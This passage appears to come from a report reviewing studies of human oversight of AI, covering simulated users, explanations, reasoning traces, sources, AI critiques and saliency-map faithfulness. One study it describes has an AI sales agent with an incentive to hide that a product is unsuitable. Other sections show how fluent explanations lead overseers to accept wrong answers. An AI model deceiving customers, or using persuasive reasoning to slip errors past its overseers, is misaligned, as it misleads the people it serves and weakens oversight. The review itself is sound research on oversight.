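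The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent had failed in all five test runs with simulated customers, and at the easiest it had succeeded in all five. They then asked real people to play the customer. For difficulty level i, let hᵢ be the agent's success rate with real people, sᵢ its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ the share of the real conversations at that level. Then:

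Calibration error = sum over all levels of wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. On average, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of simulated conversations and 45.2% of conversations with people in the United States, a difference of about five points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, its success rate with real customers was 39.0%.

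The method creates part of this error. Seshadri and colleagues used the simulator's own five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it has a 17% chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then count as having a success rate of zero. Even a perfect simulator would therefore show some calibration error.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models. They measured difficulty by the average across all the models so that it would depend less on any one of them. The calibration error between groups of real people was 8.1 points, which shows how much error to expect. GPT-4o came close at 9.6, while GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2.

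Despite its good result, GPT-4o did not behave like a real customer. Zhou and colleagues also scored communication style on a scale where 100 means the same average behaviour as real people. GPT-4o scored 31.5, while groups of real people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were generally too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and tried something else without comment when the agent made a mistake that a person would have complained about. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

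The choice of model for the simulated customer also affects the result. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer changed the agent and the simulated customer at the same time, a nine-point gain might come entirely from the new customer. Part of the difference may also be due to newer models having the tasks in their training data.

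Simulating only one kind of customer can hide differences between real customers. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success rates grew to nearly 19 points, although the second group had only 22 people of that age. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for education and experience with AI. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference. Differences between younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

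Changing the simulated customer's instructions did not reliably reduce the calibration error. Asking the customer to be less polite reduced the error by 6.2 points for Indian participants but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each type. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would concentrate on the agent's errors and might overlook the misunderstandings and incomplete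 requests that cause most failures with real customers.

### Do simulations get the size of an effect right?

To estimate how much a design change would help, a simulation has to predict the difference between two designs. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this with an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They then decided whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up themselves. The published results give 15 rates of reliance on the AI, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of certainty.

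Wang and Hu gave the same choice to several open models from 2024. The best of them, Mistral Small, differed from people by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 rates. The researchers then looked at differences between subjects, such as how much more people relied on the AI for mathematics than for law. They compared Mistral Small's error with two reference points:

| Prediction of the differences between subjects | Average error |
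|---|---|
| Another group of 50 people (estimated) | 3.5 points |
| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | 4.6 points |
| Mistral Small | 8.3 points |

The simulation did worse than a guess made without one. This was a hard test, because the subject made little difference to real people and a study of 50 people measures small differences imprecisely. That is also why the two reference points are so close together. How certain the AI sounded had a much larger effect, so it provides a clearer test. Real people relied on the AI about 77 points more when it sounded certain than when it sounded unsure, while those simulated with Mistral Small relied on it only about 32 points more.

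A model can therefore rank the rates well and still make large errors. Another model, Qwen 72B, put the 15 rates in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.87), but its average error was 30.9 points for the rates and 19.6 for the differences between subjects. Most of the ranking reflects the fact that people rely more on confident answers.

Giving the simulated people varied personas didn't solve the problem. When Wang and Hu did this with the small model Phi 3.5 mini, its error in the level of reliance fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. A developer who checked only the level would have concluded that the personas worked. Wang and Hu did not test any leading commercial model, so their figures don't show how well the best current simulators would do.

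A simulation can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In one scenario that Cohen and colleagues ran with both simulated and real people, an AI sales agent had a reason to hide that a product was unsuitable. In some conversations, the customer could see parts of the AI's private reasoning. A language model rated how truthful the agent was. Showing the reasoning lowered these ratings with simulated customers but raised them with real customers, even though the real customers themselves judged the agent less truthful when they saw its reasoning. A designer who relied on the automatic ratings would therefore have missed this loss of trust even when testing with real people.

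The same study also found that personality mattered less with real people, but the evidence for this is weaker. The simulated users were split evenly between high and low agreeableness, but only 25 of the 290 real participants scored low. The statistical method also does not test whether individual effects could be due to chance.

Other human habits can make simulated comparisons between designs unreliable. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes an experiment on methods for learning a user's preferred writing style, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with real people. The results differed greatly, partly because people were willing to accept text that was merely good enough and had trouble with the interface.

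### Tests with current models

A model's greater knowledge can make the people it simulates less realistic. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the user's next message in real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. In each conversation, the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang compared how often the real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said.

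| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

Real people objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them. GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether or not the assistant disagreed. Claude Sonnet and Opus showed a difference closer to that of real people, but they objected more than twice as often as real people did. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so their figures are less precise.

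When GPT-6 Luna played the user, its replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant agreed with the user, Luna objected 16% of the time if the assistant's position was correct and 58% if it was wrong. Real people objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user made a mistaken argument about black holes and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna explained what was wrong with it.

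If simulated people checking an AI's work recognise more of its errors than real people do, their catch rate will probably be too high as well, although objecting in a chat isn't the same as ending with the right answer. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and people wrongly override 5% of its right answers. If real people catch 20% of its errors, the team gets 875 cases right, fewer than the AI alone. If simulated people catch 50%, the simulated team gets 905 right, so the simulation would wrongly show the team beating the AI.

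Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies made its overall rate of pushback more realistic but did not make it respond more strongly to disagreement. The better remedy was telling Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown. Luna then corrected its own side of the argument less often, but it still objected to most of the incorrect challenges.

The study has weaknesses. Language models labelled the conversations and judged who was right, and the choice of judge affected the results. The real users were also replying to assistants from 2023 to 2025. Still, the large differences between the simulators are a good reason to test each one separately.

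### The case for simulation

The strongest evidence that simulated people are useful comes from training AI assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary language model told to act like a user. Another was the same model after further training on real people's messages from WildChat.

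They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. At each step, the person chose the better response.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human data, against the original assistant | 58.1% |
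| Trained with the simulator based on human data, against the one trained with role-playing | 57.3% |

Practice with the role-playing simulator brought the assistant no detectable benefit, even though its scores with that simulator had risen sharply. Practice with the simulator based on human data did help. In further tests that used AI judges, a larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant only when it was trained on human messages. The assistant that practiced with the 14-billion-parameter human-data simulator beat the original in 68.4% of comparisons, and the one that practiced with the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 75.0%.

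This is good evidence that simulated people can help build an assistant, but weaker evidence that they can help approve one. Participants judged which text they preferred, and people can prefer an answer that contains an error they haven't noticed. Suh and colleagues did not measure how often people caught the assistants' mistakes.

A simulator trained on human data from one activity may also be unrealistic in another. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator trained on real conversations from WildChat, scored 62.0 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' overall index of realism in the customer-service tasks. GPT-4o-mini, which was only given instructions, scored 72.1, and groups of real people scored 92.7. UserLM-8B is a small model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training data, but it does show that training on real conversations doesn't guarantee realism in other activities.

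A convincing style also doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write messages that a judge could not tell apart from a particular person's. When people saw a real chat message next to a simulated one, they picked the simulated one as the real person's 57% of the time. For Reddit comments, they did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But a simulated volunteer could sound exactly like a real one and still catch twice as many wrong labels.

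### What a simulator must show

The evidence needed to trust a simulator depends on its use. Developers who use it only to search for faults need little evidence of realism, because engineers can replay each fault on the real software. To choose between designs, developers need evidence that the simulator has ranked similar designs correctly. To decide whether an improvement is worth making, they need evidence that the simulator estimates the size of differences accurately. An approver checking whether a team meets a fixed standard needs accurate estimates of the team's actual performance, including separate catch rates and false-override rates.

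*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common practice it calls "validate-then-simulate". Researchers first show that simulated and real people give similar results in one study, then use the simulated people in others. The similarity may not carry over to the later studies. If simulated volunteers match real ones when checking clear daytime photographs, that is little evidence that they will also match on foggy photographs at the end of a night shift. The first study should therefore use the same kind of task and user as the later ones, and an AI with similar errors. The developers should not have used the human data from the first study to adjust the simulator.

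Developers should also compare the simulator's predictions with those from simple alternatives, such as using the AI's score alone or assuming that the design change has no effect, and with those from a second group of real people. A useful simulator should predict better than the simple alternatives and, at best, can be expected to predict about as well as the second group. Developers should report the results for different groups of users and repeat the simulation with another language model. If the design that performs better depends on which model plays the user, the simulation does not establish which design is better.

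Testing the catch rate takes more real data than testing overall accuracy, because only the cases the AI gets wrong can be used. Suppose a simulation predicts that volunteers will catch 80% of wrong labels. If the software mislabels 5% of images, a trial with real volunteers needs about 2,000 images to include 100 wrong labels. If the volunteers catch 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 60% to 78%, which excludes the predicted 80%. Running more simulations would make the 80% figure more precise but not more accurate. The developers should use the trial's catch rate to estimate how many wrong labels will reach the planner, and correct the simulated volunteers before using them to predict anything else.

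## Which explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

If a trial shows that people miss most of an AI's errors, designers often add an explanation feature, hoping that wrong answers will come with poor reasons and people will doubt them. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who saw an AI's explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone scored 51%, the AI 87% and the team 75%. The explanations might have raised the team's score simply by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

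### A test with evenly matched partners

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI scored about equally. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not earn it just by copying the AI.

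Some workers had no AI. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a researcher. Some explanations also made a case for the second-best answer.

On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. People who saw explanations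 accepted more of the AI's advice without getting better at telling which advice to accept.

Confidence was hard to improve on because most of the errors were already in the cases where the AI was less confident. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made one error in the 25 cases where it was most confident and seven in the other 25. If people accepted its answers in the confident half and judged the rest themselves with their usual accuracy of 82%, they would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%, the same as the beer teams.

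### Explanations as proof

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze on which an AI draws a proposed route from the entrance to the exit. Finding a route may mean exploring many dead ends, but a person can check this one by following the line and looking for walls. If the line crosses none, the answer is right, however the AI found it.

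The drawing proves only that a route exists. If it crosses a wall, the person knows that this route fails but not whether another one works. The drawing also can't show that the route is the shortest. Suppose the AI claims that exit A is the nearest and draws a 40-step route to it. The person can confirm the 40 steps, but exit B might be 30 steps away by a route the AI didn't draw.

Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to every exit would solve this problem, but they did not test it. A person could compare the three lengths, but would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist. To prove that, the AI could, for example, write a number in every square, starting with 0 at the entrance, so that connected squares never differ by more than 1. Each step can then raise the number by at most 1, so nobody can reach an exit marked 40 in fewer than 40 steps. A computer could check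 all 2,500 squares of a 50 × 50 maze instantly, but few people would try to check them by hand.

The same type of explanation can prove an AI's answer in one task and not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader doesn't need to check further. But highlighted praise for the special effects is only weak evidence that a film review is positive, because the last sentence might call the film terrible.

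Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the human–AI team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three others, the team outperformed both, but it also did so without explanations. The explanations allowed verification only in the remaining five, and in all five the team outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of their classifications are disputable. Bansal and colleagues had listed one of the five, a quiz study, among the experiments in which the AI would have done better alone.

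A person who recognises an error must still find the right answer to catch it. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would score 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% with this AI, and someone who is 50% accurate alone would score 55%. Both would recognise every error, but their catch rates would be 80% and 50%, the same as their accuracy alone.

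### When checking is worth the effort

People may not use a proof even if they have one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

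Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

- **Harder mazes.** A highlighted route did not detectably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but it did in mazes of 50 × 50.
- **Harder explanations.** Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same route as the highlights, but people who received them accepted more wrong answers. The directions were no better than having no explanation.
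- **Obvious errors.** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher pay.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A larger bonus makes it worth spending longer on each check. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always leads to the right answer, each check earns an average of 0.2 cents with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one. The studies normally paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so it is worth spending up to roughly 0.6 seconds on a check for the low bonus and 30 seconds for the high one.

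These results show that people can use explanations to avoid overreliance without anyone forcing them to think harder. But the mazes were unusually favourable, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. The blue route also required software that could detect the wall, and in a real product such software could reject the route before anyone saw it.

### Apparent exceptions

The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment don't seem to fit either account. Highlighted words can't prove that a review is positive, but they made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because these errors were easy to spot. Most people judged the same reviews correctly without help, and workers on this task were the most likely to report ignoring the AI. The result also comes from only eight reviews. It shows that people can catch errors when the task is easy, but not that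 the highlights let them verify the AI's answers.

An explanation can also expose a serious flaw without proving the right answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld accept that such cases occur but expect them to be rare, because AI systems often make errors for plausible reasons. The patient may still have cancer, in which case rejecting the diagnosis would be a mistake.

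*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of an AI's fairness in a parole experiment. In it, 48 non-experts in the United States decided whether to grant or deny parole. The researchers took the profiles from real criminal records and altered them to be equally serious across races and sexes. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations were right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers.

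Nobody at a parole hearing can verify whether a prisoner will reoffend, and these charts gave no clue about whether a particular recommendation was right. As Fok and Weld's account would predict, accuracy hardly changed, at 60% for people working alone, 59% with the AI and 60% with the charts. Agreement with the AI fell from 59% to 57%, which could be due to chance. The system's usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100.

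Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but their study is weak evidence for this. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. However, the gap expected from chance shrinks as people make more decisions. Someone who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps follow this pattern closely, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the different numbers of decisions to be insignificant.

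They also report that 45% of parole denials were correct when participants decided alone, and 63% when they had the charts. Small numbers may have distorted this result too. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of their pooled denials must have been correct, which conflicts with the 45% figure.

### What each feature lets a person check

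| Feature | What a person can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | whether the AI used relevant parts of the case | whether it weighed them correctly or missed something |
| Similar examples | whether the case resembles others with known answers | whether the resemblance matters |
| Counterfactuals | which changes to the case would change the AI's answer | whether the answer is right for the actual case |
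| Confidence | nothing directly, but it suggests where to look | errors that the AI makes confidently |
| Cited sources | whether a trusted text supports the answer | whether the text is correct and complete |
| Reasoning steps | individual calculations and premises | missing steps and facts from elsewhere |
| AI-written critique | each objection it raises | errors it does not mention |
| Code with tests, or a formal proof | whether the tests pass or the proof is valid, using software | whether the tests or the proved statement match what the user needs |

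Similar examples might help someone identify a bird, because they can compare it with labelled photographs. In the one study of this kind that Fok and Weld list, teams that saw similar images did better than either the person or the AI alone, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

A counterfactual explanation might be that a bank's AI would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. This could help the applicant, but it does not tell the loan officer whether the refusal was right. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found conflicting results on counterfactuals. In some studies, they left users feeling better informed and made them spend more time on the recommendation, while in others they only added mental work. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many such contradictions to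 differences between tasks and users that researchers fail to report. For example, experienced doctors may need little explanation of a single recommendation, because they can judge the patient's data directly.

An AI's confidence score is useful only if it is lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their AI's confidence scores because the originals were unreliable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which information about an AI's uncertainty reduced overreliance or helped people recognise unreliable advice.

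### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the answer is wrong. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Players of a game had written the claims to fool others. GPT-3.5 read ten passages from Wikipedia and explained whether each claim was true. It was right 78% of the time.

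| What people saw | Their accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Their accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

The last group saw no single verdict from the AI, so its row covers the same claims as the other rows but different explanations.

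People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 74% and 73%. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. The most common way people caught an error was by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where a judge had died and been buried, then gave details that supported the claim.

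Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Under the team-accuracy formula given earlier, a new feature raises team accuracy if the rise in the catch rate, divided by the rise in the false-override rate, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. Here the ratio is 21/14 = 1.5, so showing both sides would help only with an AI that is right less than 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right more often than that.

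### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and source links separately. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. The researchers prepared the AI's answers with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity, and chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

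The last column of the table applies the observed rates to an AI that is right 90% of the time.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy in the study | Projected accuracy with a 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
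| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in how often people caught wrong answers.

Sources alone produced the best overall result in the study. If people behaved the same way with an AI that is right more than about 57% of the time, showing both features would do better. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would do much worse than the AI alone in all four versions. This projection is probably too pessimistic, since people might reject fewer answers from a better AI, and the questions were unusually misleading. Even so, a test with an AI that is wrong half the time may not identify the best feature for a more accurate one.

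Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. They chose to check, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they usually answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

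Contradictions helped too. In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, the details did not fit the conclusion. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30% of the time after an inconsistent explanation and 17% after a consistent one. The researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, so part of this difference may come from the three questions involved. Contradictions are also an unreliable safeguard, because a model could write more consistent explanations without giving better answers.

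### Reasoning steps

Many newer models produce a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether these traces help people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. High school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

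| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their totals fit this conclusion well for one-sided arguments, with which people rejected the smallest share of wrong answers, but less well for traces. People who saw a trace accepted 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, a difference of 21 points. The difference was also 21 points with two-sided arguments, and 8 points with the answer alone.

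Overall accuracy was therefore 60% with both traces and two-sided arguments when half the answers were wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same rates would give 73% for traces and 66% for two-sided arguments. On wrong answers, two-sided arguments did six points better than no explanation, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

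The way a model lays out its steps may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions generated by GPT-5 (August 2025) in six formats, including a direct answer, a plain list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller ones. The researchers planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions and asked people to find it.

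People preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors with plain steps. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms on correct solutions, and they trusted these formats but were less willing to check them. Designers who choose a format by user preference could therefore pick one that is worse for catching mistakes. The test used short problems of about four steps with planted arithmetic slips, which may be easier to find than errors the model makes itself.

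Real traces can be much longer. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people described traces as too long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model changed direction. Some checked the initial plan, others checked key assumptions, and several used a web browser or their own knowledge. In the cost-benefit account, a long trace contains more to check, but each check takes more effort.

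### Critiques and machine checks

A second AI could reduce this effort by pointing out possible errors. Suppose the first AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the second flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. The person then has 170 answers to check instead of 1,000, and nearly half of those 170 are wrong. But someone who checks only the flagged answers will miss the other 20 errors.

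Scientific peer review provides some evidence on AI critiques, although in this case the AI checks people's work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The review system found more of the errors planted in published papers than an ordinary language model did. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people found the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also complained that the system misread some equations and tables, was poor at judging which problems were important, and wrote too much. These results don't show how many more errors a reviewer catches with the AI's help.

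A critique can also make people's judgements more alike. In a small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper based on the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish that the critique caused this agreement, but they illustrate the risk that people who rely on the same critique will overlook the same problems.

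A convincing explanation may mislead the critic too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested language models as judges on a set of factual answers, only 23% of which were right. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 58% of the answers without the reasoning behind them, and more when the reasoning was included. Developers should therefore test a critic on wrong answers that come with persuasive reasoning.

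Software can check some answers more strictly. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the rules. If it writes code, software can run tests on it. These checks don't rely on the AI's account of its work, and they aren't affected by fatigue.

The person still has to check that the proved statement or the tests express what users need. In the food-delivery team, software could prove that a drone's route avoids every obstacle on the map, but not that the map is right, so a volunteer would still need to check whether the road is flooded.

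### Making people decide first or slow down

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice, by requiring them to answer first, imposing a delay, or showing the advice only on request. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they make people think about the case before they can accept an answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that with such measures people accepted wrong advice less often, but also accepted correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

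Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how it changes both the catch rate and the false-override rate. Suppose that, with an AI that is right 90% of the time, a delay raises the catch rate from 30% to 45% and the false-override rate from 3% to 6%. People would catch 50% more errors, but the team would get 891 of 1,000 cases right instead of 903. The catch rate rose by five times as many percentage points as the false-override rate, but with this AI it has to rise by more than nine times as many for the team to improve.

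The same delay could help if it applied only where the AI is less reliable. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was right in 24 of the 25 cases where it was most confident, so the required ratio was 24. In the other 25, it was right in 18 and wrong in 7, so the required ratio was about 2.6. A delay with a ratio of five would improve results in the less confident half and worsen them in the more confident half.

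Bansal and colleagues tried a similar idea, showing an argument for the second-best answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have known they should doubt the AI without knowing the right answer. The design also gave them no help with errors the AI made confidently.

Another option is to give people evidence for and against each possible answer but no recommendation, so they have to decide themselves. Fok and Weld warn that forcing designs like this can take more time and effort and leave users less satisfied. They suggest that easily verified explanations could make such designs more effective by reducing the effort required.

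People who have too much to check will choose for themselves where to look. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI that graded students' tests first tried to regrade every test by hand. They soon found this unworkable and proposed concentrating on tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students who might have failed because the AI gave them too few points. This would use limited time well if the AI's errors were concentrated in those tests, but the overseers would need to check a random sample of the other tests to find out.

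## How can an explanation feature itself be tested?

Experiments on other teams can suggest which explanation feature to try, but designers still have to test the one they build. They need to know whether the explanation reflects what drove the AI's output, whether people can use it to predict or check the AI, and whether it improves the team's decisions. Three made-up features for the food-delivery team's label-checking screen show how a feature can pass one of these tests and fail another.

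| Feature | Reports what drove the label? | Lets the volunteer predict or check the software? | Improves decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full record of the software's internal calculations | yes | no, because nobody could read it all | no |
| A true note that the software labels any shiny surface as water | yes | yes, the volunteer can predict its labels | no, if the volunteer can't tell wet tarmac from water either |
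| A second photograph of the road, which the software never used | no | yes, the volunteer can check the label | yes, if the volunteer looks at it |

### Does the explanation report what drove the output?

An explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful to the model. To check its faithfulness, testers change the model or its input and see whether the explanation changes as it should.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods for highlighting the parts of an image behind a neural network's answer. In one test, they replaced the network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases what the network learned, so highlights that stay the same can't show what that was. In the other test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a second network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared the two networks'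 highlights on the same images.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the first test because their highlights stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. GradCAM passed, and so did the simplest method, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. With two other methods, the shape of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, although the highlights no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. Some highlights closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. Someone judging by eye could easily take an outline of the bird as evidence that the network had used the bird to reach its answer.

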